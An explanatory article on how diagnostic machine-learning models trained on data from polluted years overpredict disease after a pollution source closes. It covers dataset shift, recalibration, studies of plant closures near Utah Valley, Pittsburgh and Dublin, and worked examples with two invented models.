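# Outdated training data in medical machine learning: how an accurate model comes to overdiagnose

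## What a diagnostic model learns, and how its training data become outdated

A diagnostic model is a computer program that takes what a clinic has recorded about a patient (age, symptoms, blood results, perhaps an X-ray) and returns a probability that the patient has a particular disease. Developers now build most such models by machine learning, in which an algorithm finds the rules in the records of earlier patients instead of a person writing them by hand. Those records reflect how common the disease was, and what caused it, in particular years and places. If one of the causes later goes away because a polluting plant closes, a treatment improves, or an epidemic ends, the model stays the same until somebody updates it, and it can keep diagnosing the disease at the old rate.

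No study seems to have followed one diagnostic model through the closure of a pollution source and counted the mistaken diagnoses. The evidence has to be pieced together from disease rates after such closures, the mathematics of prediction when a disease becomes rarer, older risk scores with decades of follow-up, and tests of newer models on later patients. In all of this work, finding wrong predictions requires outcome data, which are records of what patients turned out to have, made independently of the model. Where nobody keeps such records, the errors can go unnoticed.

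### Learning from past patients

Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, describe the usual procedure. The developers gather *n* examples, each with a set of measurements *x* and an outcome *y* (1 if the patient had the disease, 0 if not). The algorithm then searches a family of candidate functions *f* for the one with the smallest average error on those examples. With the squared difference as the measure of error, that average is

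(1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

Suppose 100 past patients had identical records and 30 of them had the disease. If the model gives each of them a risk *p*, its average squared error is 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p², which is smallest at p = 0.3. The best estimate training can find for such patients is therefore the fraction of them who had the disease during the training years. Real models smooth over many kinds of patients at once, but they still reproduce historical frequencies.

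All this assumes that future patients come from the same population as the training examples, an assumption that Dockès and colleagues call crucial. The standard test of a new model doesn't check it. Developers hold back a random part of their data and measure the model's error there. This is a good way to detect overfitting, where a model has picked up chance patterns, but it can't detect ageing because the held-back patients come from the same years as the rest. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Calibration* that the average predicted risk will match the observed rate on such a test anyway. A larger dataset from the same source doesn't help either, because adding more records from 2005, for example, only gives a more precise picture of patients in 2005.

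### From a risk to a decision

A clinic acts on the model's probabilities by choosing a threshold. Every patient whose predicted risk reaches it gets further care, such as a second test, a referral or a drug. Several measures describe how well this works. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, so its prevalence (the share of a population that has it) is 10%. The model flags 170 patients, of whom 80 have the disease and 90 do not.

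| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of ill people the model flags | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| Specificity | Share of healthy people it does not flag | 810 of 900, or 90% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who have the disease | 80 of 170, or 47% |
| Discrimination | How well the model ranks ill people above healthy ones, usually measured by the AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | With an AUC of 0.8, the ill person gets the higher risk in 80 of 100 random pairs of one ill and one healthy person |
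| Calibration | Agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies | Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, 10 have the disease |

A model can discriminate well between patients and still be badly calibrated. If every predicted risk in a clinic is 50% too high, the ranking of patients stays the same and so does the AUC. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of two British models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In a test on 2 million patients, the AUCs were almost equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

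This fault is called overprediction, meaning that predicted risks are systematically higher than observed frequencies. The simplest check is the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of events that happened divided by the number the model predicted. A ratio below 1 means the model predicts too many events. For example, if it predicts 100 cases and 50 occur, the ratio is 0.5. The usual first remedy is recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks to current frequencies without retraining the whole model. The check and the remedy both require outcome data, and researchers often skip the check even when they have the data. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a recent review of risk models in heart surgery, cites repeated findings that studies of machine-learning models omit calibration more often than any other measure.

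Comparing the prevalence of a condition in the training data with its prevalence where the model is used is not enough to tell which way the model errs. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for obstructed coronary arteries developed with data from 18 centres, where 31% of the patients had the condition. The model overestimated the risk in Innsbruck, even though 44% of the patients there had it.

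### What "overdiagnosis" covers

Overdiagnosis, in loose use, means calling too many people ill, which covers quite different errors. One is the false positive, in which the model flags someone who turns out, on further investigation, not to have the disease. Another is overpredicted risk, in which the model's estimated probability is too high. For example, a patient is told her risk is 30% when only 10% of people like her now have the disease. This isn't a diagnosis, and she may in fact be ill, but the inflated estimate can put her above a threshold.

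In *Overdiagnosis*, Brodersen, Schwartz and colleagues define the term strictly, as the diagnosis of a condition that meets the agreed criteria for disease but would never have harmed the person. Their clearest example is thyroid cancer in South Korea, where incidence rose 6.4-fold between 1999 and 2008. Screening found most of these cancers, 95% of them were smaller than 20 mm, and the death rate stayed about the same. Few people outside medicine use the word in this strict sense. In the *Survey of public definitions of the term 'overdiagnosis' in the UK*, 7.7% of participants who had come across the word before gave a definition consistent with it, as did 0.4% of those who hadn't.

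Outdated training data produce false positives and overpredicted risks directly. They can also produce strict overdiagnosis indirectly, when inflated risk estimates send more people for scans and biopsies that turn up more harmless disease. Brodersen and colleagues point to general practitioners who order many PSA tests (a blood test for prostate cancer). These doctors have more patients diagnosed with prostate cancer, yet mortality is the same as among the patients of doctors who order few. Brodersen and colleagues also caution that extra testing doesn't always have this effect, and their examples don't involve a model with old data, so the indirect effect is plausible but still inferred rather than observed.

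If the model does overdiagnose, the problem will be hard to detect, because the biopsy of a harmless tumour comes back positive and the hospital will record the model's flag as correct.

### How the world and the data drift apart

Dataset shift is the general term for any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, use "site" for a place and a time together, so the same hospital ten years later is a different site. Write X for what the clinic records about a patient and Y for whether the patient has the disease. Then the main forms are these:

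- Prevalence shift, or label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not. The disease becomes rarer or commoner, while ill people look as ill people did and healthy people as healthy people did. A type of pneumonia becomes half as common but looks the same on an X-ray.
- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. A city hospital takes over some rural practices and sees more 70-year-olds, but a 70-year-old with given test results has the same risk as before.
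- Concept shift: P(Y | X) changes, so a patient with given recorded characteristics has a different risk. Fever stopped being the same evidence of bacterial sepsis once COVID-19 arrived, and the University of Michigan Hospital switched off its sepsis alert in April 2020, as Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*.

The categories overlap. If a disease becomes rarer and its signs stay the same, then by Bayes' rule the risk for a patient with given signs also falls, so a prevalence shift also changes P(Y | X). This change is regular, and Dockès and colleagues note that a single correction for the new prevalence fixes it without a new model. Other concept shifts can raise the risk for some patients and lower it for others, and no single correction can fix them.

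Lasko and colleagues observe that a disease's prevalence varies between sites because the prevalence of its causes varies. The kind of shift that a plant closure produces therefore depends on how much of the cause the clinic records. Suppose smoke from the plant gave people a lung disease. If the model's inputs include each patient's measured exposure, the closure mainly makes high exposures rarer. This is a covariate shift, and the predictions can stay right. If the inputs include only a home address, the model has learned that living in one neighbourhood is dangerous, which is no longer true. This is a concept shift. If nothing in the inputs reflects exposure, the disease just becomes rarer. This is a prevalence shift as long as the remaining patients look like the earlier ones, which they may not if smoke caused a distinctive form of the disease.

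Training data can become outdated in ways other than the disappearance of a pollution source. Finlayson and colleagues group the common causes under technology, population and setting, and behaviour, and give the evidence for their examples in the *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*. They don't list pollution separately, but it would fall under changes in disease incidence. Their example there is a model that read chest X-rays for pneumonia and did poorly at hospitals with different rates of the disease. Google Flu Trends, a program that estimated influenza levels in the United States, is a better example of change over time. It relied too heavily on simple seasonal trends, missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic altogether, and markedly overestimated influenza in later years.

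Changes in treatment can also make training data outdated. One model of cardiovascular risk has become increasingly miscalibrated, and the best available explanation is the use of statins, which lower cholesterol. A better laboratory test can cause similar problems. Older assays for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, were positive almost exclusively in heart attacks, while newer, more sensitive assays are positive in a variety of conditions. A model that learned from the old assay that detectable troponin means a heart attack would presumably diagnose too many heart attacks with the new one.

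Changes to coding and disease definitions can alter the recorded rate of a disease when nobody's health has changed. When American insurers and hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10, the next edition of the international disease codes, one in six diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell by over 20% in claims data from more than 18 million adults. New billing rules for sepsis brought a 2.8-fold rise in recorded severe sepsis almost immediately, while the reported death rate among these patients fell. Psychiatrists changed the definition of autism in 2013 with the fifth edition of their diagnostic manual. Anyone who checks a model against hospital codes has to account for such changes, because the use of the codes can shift as well as the model.

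Finally, patients' behaviour can change. After Angelina Jolie made her own case public, more women referred themselves for genetic testing for breast cancer. More generally, Finlayson and colleagues argue that people who come forward after such news may have fewer symptoms or none, so a model trained on earlier patients is then used on a different kind of patient.

### An old problem

In 1961 Warner, Toronto and colleagues published *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis*, which Lasko and colleagues count as the first working probabilistic model of symptoms and disease. The model covered congenital heart disease and used a table of 33 diagnoses (one of them "normal") and 50 findings, in which each cell held the probability of that finding in that disease. To diagnose a patient, the computer multiplied the frequency of each disease by the probabilities of the patient's findings in that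 disease, then divided each product by the sum of the products for all the diseases. Warner's group filled the table from published data, from 1,035 patients referred to their own laboratory and, for rare defects, from estimates.

Warner's group wrote that the frequencies of the diseases and the ages of the patients might vary from one population to the next, but that the other probabilities "should remain constant from one laboratory to the next". In present-day terms, they expected prevalence shift and ruled out most other kinds of dataset shift. Warner, Toronto and Veasy (1964), in *Experience with Baye's Theorem for Computer Analysis of Congenital Heart Disease*, reported that the method was as accurate as an experienced specialist at their own site. It failed on data from elsewhere. Lasko and colleagues recount that Robert Bruce and Stephen Yarnall, who followed up the work in 1966 with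 data from three sites, blamed differences in the conditional probabilities, which Warner's group had expected to stay constant. In 1973 the physician Alvan Feinstein argued that probabilistic diagnosis was flawed in principle, because the accuracy, the prevalence and even the definitions of clinical observations differed from site to site.

The largest early body of evidence came from gastroenterology. De Dombal, Staniland and Clamp (1981), in *Geographical variation in disease presentation*, drew on international studies of 6,000 patients with acute abdominal pain, 1,500 with inflammatory bowel disease and 1,300 with bleeding in the upper gut. Both the frequency of the diseases and the probability of each symptom within a disease varied from place to place, enough to threaten the widespread use of any automated system. De Dombal came to doubt that data from one site could ever yield a diagnostic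 program that worked at others. But according to Lasko and colleagues, he found that probabilities pooled from all the sites performed much better than those from a single other site, though not quite as well as a site's own. He and his co-authors therefore called for large multinational collections of cases. Such collections address differences between places, but their records still become outdated.

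## What happened to disease rates when polluting plants closed

How quickly a model's training data become outdated depends on how quickly disease rates change once the cause is gone. Researchers have good evidence on this for air pollution, because sometimes a factory closes or a fuel goes out of use on a known date while the people nearby stay. They call such an event a natural experiment because the change is abrupt enough to compare people's health before and after, even though nobody assigned them to clean or dirty air.

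### The steel mill in Utah Valley

Utah Valley lies high in the mountains, and in winter stagnant air often traps pollution near the ground. In the 1980s the valley's main source of particle pollution was a large steel mill built during the Second World War. The mill shut on 1 August 1986 and reopened on 1 September 1987, so researchers could compare the winter without it to the winters before and after.

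*Respiratory disease associated with community air pollution and a steel mill* (Pope, 1989) compared hospital admissions for pneumonia, pleurisy, bronchitis and asthma with levels of PM10, airborne particles less than 10 micrometres across. In winters when the mill was running, PM10 levels were nearly double those of the winter when it was shut, and children's admissions were two to three times as high. In months when the daily PM10 level exceeded 150 micrograms per cubic metre, average admissions nearly tripled among children but rose by only 44% among adults. Admissions for bronchitis and asthma tracked PM10 levels more closely than those for pneumonia and pleurisy.

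Weather can't explain the drop in children's hospital admissions that winter. Ransom and Pope (2013), in *Air Pollution and School Absenteeism*, counted the days of stagnant air in six school years and found the most severe episodes in 1986–87, when the mill was shut. Nor can a gradual improvement in children's health explain the drop, because admissions rose again once the mill reopened. Ransom and Pope also thought it unlikely that families moving away after losing their jobs had affected the results, since the mill provided only a small fraction of the valley's jobs and the schools they studied were growing. At one of those schools, the absence rate fell by about 0.7 percentage points in the year of the closure, so the effect reached children who were not ill enough to be hospitalized.

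A mild season for flu and other infections is harder to rule out, because there was only one winter without the mill. One check is to look at places that had no closure, and *Respiratory hospital admissions associated with PM10 pollution in Utah, Salt Lake, and Cache Valleys* (1991) extended the work to two more valleys. Another is to test the dust itself. *Combinations of Epidemiological and Experimental Studies in Air Pollution Research*, a review, describes an experiment in which Ghio and Devlin extracted particles from old air filters and put them into the lungs of nonsmoking volunteers. Extracts from periods when the mill was open caused more inflammation and injury. A mild flu season could not produce that result, though the experiment didn't measure how many admissions the dust caused.

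### Shenango Coke Works and the interrupted time series

The Shenango Coke Works, near Pittsburgh, heated coal to make coke for the steel industry until it closed permanently in January 2016. In an interrupted time series study, Wuyue Yu and George Thurston of New York University compared hospital records from the surrounding ZIP codes for the three years before and the three years after the closure.

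The design answers a problem with simple before-and-after comparisons, which is that visits may have been falling already. The researcher first fits a trend to the weeks before the event, then extends it past the event to estimate what would have happened otherwise. A common form of the model is

log(expected visits in week *t*) = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *dD*(*t* − *T*)

Here *T* is the week of the closure, and *D* is 0 before it and 1 after it. The first two terms describe the old trend. The coefficient *c* is the step at the closure, and *d* is the change in slope afterwards. If *c* is −0.23, visits drop immediately to about 79% of the expected number. Researchers usually add terms for the season, because respiratory illness peaks in winter. They then repeat the analysis at control sites, where no plant closed. If visits drop there too, the cause is probably something that affected the whole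 region, such as a change in insurance.

HealthDay's *Coal coking plant closure tied to immediate and long-term respiratory health benefits* (2025) reports Yu and Thurston's results. After the plant closed, weekly emergency visits for respiratory problems fell immediately by 20.5%, and children's visits for asthma by 41.2%. The asthma visits then fell by a further 4% a month. According to the American Thoracic Society's *Respiratory Related E.R. Visits Decreased 20 Percent After Coal-Processing Plant Closure* (2025), the 20.5% drop came within a few weeks and the 41.2% drop within a month.

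In *Sharp Drop in Asthma ER Visits After Coal-Coke Plant Shuts Down*, a 2025 interview, Thurston describes the 4% a month as a decline compared with the expected trend. If it compounds, children's asthma visits would be at about 36% of the expected number a year after the closure, and at about 14% by the end of 2018. These very large effects depend on the assumption that the old trend would have continued for three years, which nobody can observe. The immediate drop is the more secure finding because it depends much less on this assumption.

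An earlier study found a similar pattern in heart problems. NYU Langone, the university's medical centre, reported in 2023 that weekly emergency visits for heart problems near the plant fell by 42% immediately after the shutdown. Visits for injuries didn't fall, so the drop wasn't just due to fewer people living there or using the hospital. The researchers found no parallel decrease near Clairton, where another coke plant was still running, or in Johnstown, which had no comparable industry. They cautioned that neither place was a perfect control and that improvements in local diet or exercise might explain part of the difference.

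The county's health department had been more doubtful. EHN's *ER visits for asthma dropped 38%* reported in 2018 that the department's study found a 37.9% drop in emergency visits for asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) in the year after the closure. But average levels of particulate matter had fallen by only 11%, and the department's chief epidemiologist, LuAnn Brink, said that nobody had documented such a large effect from such a small change. She and her colleagues looked for changes in insurance, access to emergency rooms and the weather, and found none that would explain it. They were most troubled by Clairton, where particulate matter appeared to fall by 12% while visits for heart and lung problems rose.

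John Graham of the Clean Air Task Force, who wasn't involved in the study, had two answers. He thought much of the apparent improvement at Clairton was measurement error, because the monitor there took a reading only every sixth day. He also said that the annual average near Shenango hid a larger change on the worst days, when the highest daily level fell from 38.9 to 28.8 micrograms per cubic metre. Total particulate matter was also probably a poor measure of what had gone away, since the 2023 study found that sulphur dioxide near the plant fell by 90% and arsenic in the particles by 66%. This makes a real effect more plausible, but the exact percentages are still uncertain.

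### How the Dublin estimate came into doubt

In September 1990 the Irish government banned the sale of bituminous coal, a smoky household fuel, in Dublin. Researchers from Harvard and two Dublin institutions compared death rates in the six years before and after the ban. The Harvard Gazette announced their findings in *Report clears the air on coal ban in Dublin* (2002), and the study became a famous case for clean air. Black smoke fell by 70%. *The effect of “smoky” coal bans on chronic lung disease* (Lyons, Mao and colleagues, 2023) reports that the study also found that respiratory deaths fell by 15.5%, or about 116 a year, and cardiovascular deaths by 10.3%, or about 243 a year.

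The Dublin ban certainly cleared the smoke, but it's less clear how many deaths it prevented. *Long-term particulate matter exposure and mortality*, a review of European studies, notes that mortality also fell in several other European countries during the same period, and concludes that the comparison can't establish a causal link. A later reanalysis of the Dublin deaths found that cardiovascular mortality had been declining continuously, much as it had in the rest of Ireland, and that three severe epidemics had raised the death rate in the years before the ban. Together these could explain the whole apparent effect. The original researchers had adjusted for epidemics and for death rates elsewhere in Ireland, so the dispute is over whether their adjustments were good enough. The largest declines came in winter, when people burned the most coal, which supports the original finding.

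*The Oakville Oil Refinery Closure and Its Influence on Local Hospitalizations*, a study from Ontario, handled epidemics differently. It compared 15-week blocks centred on the week when respiratory admissions peaked each cold season, so that differences in the timing of epidemics wouldn't distort the results. It excluded 2003 because of the SARS epidemic and 2005 because the refinery closed that year. Respiratory admissions were significantly lower after the closure, but admissions for circulatory disease showed no significant change. Near Pittsburgh, the result for heart disease was different, so a drop measured at one plant may not occur at another.

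### Fewer visits are not the same as fewer people with the disease

Most of these figures count emergency visits or hospital admissions. The number of asthma visits depends on how many people have asthma and how often each of them comes in, and clean air can make visits less frequent long before it reduces the number of people with asthma. EHN interviewed Dawn Winters, who moved to a neighbourhood downwind of Shenango in 2014 and was diagnosed with asthma within a year. After the plant closed, she was able to stop taking her daily medication. If her doctor left the diagnosis in her record, she would still count as a person with asthma.

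Yu and Thurston attribute the immediate drop to fewer irritants in the airways and suggest that the later decline may reflect repair of the lungs (quoted in PhillyVoice, *After Pennsylvania coal plant closed, ER visits for childhood asthma dropped*, 2025). Both explanations are possible even if every patient still has an asthma diagnosis.

Prevalence can also fall, usually more slowly. *Particulate matter air pollution*, a review of effects on the lungs, describes growing acceptance that pollution causes new asthma as well as attacks in people who already have it, with the strongest evidence for exposure in childhood. After a closure, fewer children should therefore develop asthma each year, but those who already have it remain in the population. Preliminary figures that the paediatrician Deborah Gentile gave EHN are consistent with this slower fall in prevalence. In elementary schools near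 Shenango, the rate of diagnosed asthma fell from 25.3% to 19.1% after the closure, a relative drop of about a quarter, while the rate of uncontrolled asthma fell from 64.9% to 37.9%, a drop of more than two-fifths.

Better evidence on prevalence comes from Ireland, where the government extended the coal ban to more towns after 2010. Lyons and colleagues used five rounds of a national survey of people aged 50 and over to compare how diagnoses changed in places with and without a ban. The bans lowered the probability that a person reported a diagnosis of chronic lung disease by 3 to 5 percentage points, and the reduction for new cases was about 1 to 2.5 points. The estimate for new cases is easier to believe, because chronic lung disease is progressive and people seldom lose the diagnosis. Both estimates rely on self-reported diagnoses, and Lyons and colleagues had no comprehensive data on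 how strictly the authorities enforced the bans.

Which of these numbers matters for a diagnostic model depends on where the clinic uses it. Suppose an area has 10,000 children, 1,000 of them with asthma, and its emergency department sees 1,000 children a month, 100 of them for asthma attacks. Then a plant closes and, with everything else unchanged, asthma visits fall by 41%, as they did near Shenango.

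| | Before the closure | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the area with asthma | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) |
| Emergency visits for asthma attacks in a month | 100 | 59 |
| Emergency visits for other reasons | 900 | 900 |
| Share of emergency visits that are asthma attacks | 10% | 6.2% |

A model that screens schoolchildren for asthma would still be about right. But a model that estimates whether a child arriving in the emergency department is having an asthma attack would already have the wrong starting rate, because the drop in asthma visits lowers the prevalence of attacks among the children who arrive.

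In the Greek region of Western Macedonia, power companies partly shut down plants that burned lignite, a soft brown coal. *Impact of Lignite Combustion Air Pollution on Acute Coronary Syndrome* compares 2021 with a decade earlier. At three hospitals, the share of cardiovascular admissions due to acute coronary syndrome (which includes heart attacks) or atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) fell by half or more. This is weak evidence that the shutdowns reduced disease, because 2021 was a pandemic year and a share can also fall when other admissions rise. A model trained on the older admissions would have been outdated by 2021 whatever caused the drop.

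### What a model would have learned in the polluted years

A model trained on children's records from Utah Valley in the winter of 1985–86, when the mill was running, would have learned a rate of respiratory admissions two to three times that of the following winter. Bronchitis and asthma followed the pollution more closely than pneumonia did, so they probably made up a larger share of admissions while the mill was open. The model's starting estimate of the chance that a child with a cough had asthma would therefore have been too high once the mill closed.

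Adding more inputs would not necessarily have helped. If the developers had included the weather, the model could have learned that several days of still air bring more sick children to hospital. But Ransom and Pope found that PM10 rose much faster on stagnant days when the mill was operating. With the mill shut, the same weather meant less pollution and presumably less illness, so the relationship between weather and illness would have changed, which is called concept shift. Measured PM10 would have been a better input than the weather.

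If developers had noticed the lower rates and retrained the model on records from the closure, it would have predicted too few cases after the mill reopened in September 1987. Near Pittsburgh, a model trained on records from 2013 to 2015 to predict emergency visits would have been outdated when it was installed in the spring of 2016. None of these researchers ran such a model on the patients, so the size of its errors has to be calculated.

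## The arithmetic of a disappearing cause

Two invented models, with round numbers chosen for illustration, show how such errors arise and how large they can be. Both look for a lung disease among the 10,000 children of a town with a polluting plant, and then the plant closes. Model A uses signs of the disease, such as a cough or a shadow on an X-ray. Model B uses only the child's home address.

### A model that uses signs of the disease

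Model A has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. While the plant is running, 20% of the children have the disease. After it closes, prevalence falls to 12%, a drop of two-fifths, about as large as the immediate drop in children's asthma visits near Shenango. Suppose for now that the closure causes only a prevalence shift, so sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

| | Plant running | Plant closed |
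|---|---|---|
| Ill children | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Healthy children | 8,000 | 8,800 |
| True alarms (ill children the model flags) | 1,800 | 1,080 |
| False alarms (healthy children the model flags) | 800 | 880 |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 55% |

False alarms rise by only 80, because the model wrongly flags one in ten of the 800 additional healthy children. True alarms fall by 720, so a larger share of the remaining flags are wrong. The share of flagged children who are healthy rises from 31% before the closure to 45% afterwards. If the disease vanished altogether, the model would still flag 1,000 children, all of them healthy.

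The calculation is shorter in odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability. A prevalence of 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Then

odds that a flagged child is ill = prevalence odds × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

For Model A, the sensitivity divided by one minus the specificity is 0.9/0.1, or 9. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of disease by 9, whatever the prevalence. Before the closure, a flag raises the odds from 0.25 to 2.25, a probability of 69%. Afterwards, it raises them from 0.136 to 1.23, a probability of 55%.

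The effect is much stronger when a disease is very rare. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 11 teams built programs to find early neoplasia (abnormal growth that can be or become cancer) in images from patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the gullet's lining. The hidden test set had 23,176 images without neoplasia and 3,232 with it. The organizers expected a ratio of about 100 to 1 in routine check-ups, so they resampled the images to that ratio for scoring. Several programs were good at telling images with neoplasia from those without, but most had low positive predictive values. If a program had Model A's sensitivity and specificity, 56% of its flags would be correct on the original test set and 8% at 100 to 1.

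Prevalence differed in that competition because researchers had collected extra images of a rare condition, not because a cause of disease had disappeared. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and Dockès and colleagues note that this kind of oversampling produces prevalence shift even more often than a real change in the disease does.

### Correcting for the new prevalence

Model A's predicted risks are also too high after the closure. Suppose it gives each flagged child a risk of 69% and every other child a risk of 2.7%, which were the true rates while the plant was running. After the closure, fewer children have the signs that the model uses, so the predicted total falls from 2,000 cases to about 1,574. Only 1,200 children are ill, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.76.

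Bayes' rule provides the repair. For a child with signs *x*,

odds of disease = prevalence odds × P(*x* | ill) / P(*x* | healthy)

In a prevalence shift, only the prevalence odds change, so

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

In the example, the ratio of new to old prevalence odds is 0.136/0.25, or 0.545. A child with a predicted risk of 60% has odds of 1.5. Multiplying by 0.545 gives odds of 0.818, which is a risk of 45%. A clinic that refers children with a risk of at least 50% would no longer refer this child. Model A's two predicted risks fall from 69% to 55% and from 2.7% to 1.5%, matching the new rates exactly.

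The correction matters most for patients whose predicted risk is in the middle of the range. A risk of 99% falls only to 98%. Dockès and colleagues observe that the correction may therefore have little effect when a model separates ill and healthy people well, and that such a model may do well enough without it.

The correction doesn't change the children's ranking or the AUC, and it removes false alarms only if the clinic applies its threshold to the corrected risks. A threshold of 50% on the new scale corresponds to 65% on the old one, so the clinic would refer fewer healthy children but also fewer ill ones.

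To use the formula, a clinic needs only one new number, the current prevalence. Dockès and colleagues note that a few examples are often enough to estimate it precisely. By the usual calculation for sampling error, if the true prevalence is 12%, a random sample of about 450 children would give an estimate within 3 percentage points of it 95% of the time. The clinic still has to find out which of those children are ill, and if it can't, it has to estimate the prevalence some other way.

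### A model that uses a stand-in for the cause

Model B has learned that 40% of the 2,000 children living near the plant have the disease, compared with 10% of the other 8,000. It therefore flags every child who lives nearby. Some years after the closure, the rate near the plant has fallen to 10%, the same as everywhere else.

The children have not moved, so Model B flags the same 2,000. True alarms fall from 800 to 200 and false alarms rise from 1,200 to 1,800. The positive predictive value drops from 40% to 10%, no better than picking children at random, and the AUC drops from 0.68 to 0.50. An attentive clinic might have noticed when the number of flags from Model A fell by a quarter, but the number from Model B doesn't change.

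The prevalence correction doesn't repair Model B. Prevalence across the whole town has fallen from 16% to 10%, so the formula multiplies everyone's odds by 0.583.

| | Children near the plant | Other children | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B's predictions, before and after the closure | 40% | 10% | 1,600 |
| Model B's predictions after the correction | 28% | 6% | 1,047 |
| Actual rates after the closure | 10% | 10% | 1,000 |

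After the correction, the predicted risk for children near the old plant is still nearly three times too high, and predictions for the other 8,000 children, which had been accurate, are now too low. A clinic with a threshold of 25% would still flag all 2,000 children near the plant. Because the two errors nearly cancel, the total is almost right, and anyone who checked only the observed-to-expected ratio of 0.96 would conclude that the correction had worked.

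In the form that many risk models use, called logistic regression, Model B is

log(odds of disease) = *a* + *b* × (1 if the child lives near the plant, 0 if not)

The correction lowers the intercept, *a*, and leaves *b* unchanged, but *b* is the part that has become wrong. While the plant was running, living nearby multiplied the odds of disease by 6. After the closure it makes no difference, so *b* should be zero. To estimate the new *b*, developers need the number of ill children in each group, which they can't work out from the prevalence for the whole town.

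*Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) cites two real models for predicting dementia that failed in this way. After researchers recalibrated them by refitting the intercept, the models still underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones, as the corrected Model B does. The researchers attributed this to age, because the developers had used a younger group of people and the associations between dementia and predictors such as body mass index and cholesterol vary with age.

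### Causes, disease and effects

The closure affects the two models differently because their inputs stand in different causal relations to the disease. Lasko and colleagues draw disease as a chain:

causes → disease → effects

In the invented town, smoke in the lungs causes the lung disease, which causes the cough and the shadow on the X-ray. Lasko and colleagues argue that the immediate causes of a disease should not inherently vary between places. The most immediate cause of a heart attack, for example, is an abrupt reduction in blood flow to the heart muscle. But earlier causes, such as diet, exercise, medication and environmental exposures, vary with place and time. When these causes become rarer, so do the disease and its effects.

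Model A predicts the disease from its effects. If the plant's closure changes how common these signs are only by making the disease rarer, then correcting the model requires only the new prevalence. A home address is neither a cause nor an effect of lung disease, and it stopped indicating smoke exposure when the plant closed.

Lasko and colleagues conclude from a fuller version of the diagram that differences between places and times would not affect a model that used the true causes and effects of a disease. But clinics seldom record these directly. They record test results, images, billing codes and notes, and how they record them also varies from site to site.

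### Which models should keep their calibration

Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, uses the direction of cause and effect to predict how a model will fail when the mix of patients changes. A diagnostic model often predicts a disease from its effects. A prognostic model, which estimates the risk of a future event, often predicts an effect from its causes, such as a later heart attack from age and diabetes. When the mix of patients changes, diagnostic models should keep their discrimination but not their calibration, and the reverse should hold for prognostic models.

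For a diagnostic model, a change in the mix of ill and healthy patients is a prevalence shift. Sensitivity depends only on the scores of ill patients and specificity only on the scores of healthy ones, so neither changes when one group shrinks. The AUC doesn't change either, and all three stay the same for Model A.

For a prognostic model, a change in the mix of patients is a covariate shift. If the model gives the right risk for every combination of inputs, its predictions stay right, provided that the training data included patients like the new ones. Van Amsterdam gives the example of a model that uses age and diabetes to predict cardiovascular events over ten years, and is used first in a general practice and then in a diabetes clinic. The predicted risks remain correct at the clinic, but if all the patients there have diabetes, that input no longer helps to rank them by risk.

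Van Amsterdam tested the claim about discrimination with data from a review of cardiovascular models, which included 1,170 tests of 342 models on new patients. For each test, Van Amsterdam calculated the relative change in the AUC's excess over 0.5, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.74 counts as a 20% loss. The variance of these changes was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). This agrees with the theory, but the data included only 11 diagnostic models and 16 tests of them. The patients in those tests may also have been more like the ones used to develop the models. The review had no calibration figures, so Van Amsterdam could not test the claim about calibration.

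Some prognostic models have lost their calibration. Swaminathan and colleagues describe an American model that overestimated the risk of cardiovascular events in a modern group of patients, possibly because people's intake of salt and trans fats had changed in the decades since the model's development data were collected. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) tested survival models on patients from five centres. A method for making the models more robust improved their average calibration and had little effect on discrimination. The study attributes the improvement mainly to reducing the effects of concept shift, which may have come from differences in care and from prognostic factors that the models did not include.

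The proof covers only changes in the inputs, so these cases don't contradict it. Van Amsterdam acknowledges that predictions may become miscalibrated when variables outside the model also differ between settings. A prognostic model therefore won't necessarily stay calibrated.

### The assumption that a closed plant breaks

Van Amsterdam's proofs assume that a change of setting directly affects only one thing. For a prognostic model, this is the inputs, and the change can affect the outcome only through them. Model B resembles a prognostic model because a child's address comes before the illness, but the closure violates the assumption. It leaves the addresses as they were and changes the risk associated with them. As a result, Model B loses both its calibration and its discrimination, whereas the general rule is that a prognostic model keeps its calibration.

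The corresponding assumption for Model A is that the plant's closure changes the signs only through the disease. Real smoke could easily violate this assumption because it irritates the airways. Some healthy children might have coughed while the plant was running and stopped when it closed, in which case the model would raise fewer false alarms than before. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) uses the term confounder shift for a change in a hidden variable that influences both the inputs and the outcome, as smoke does here.

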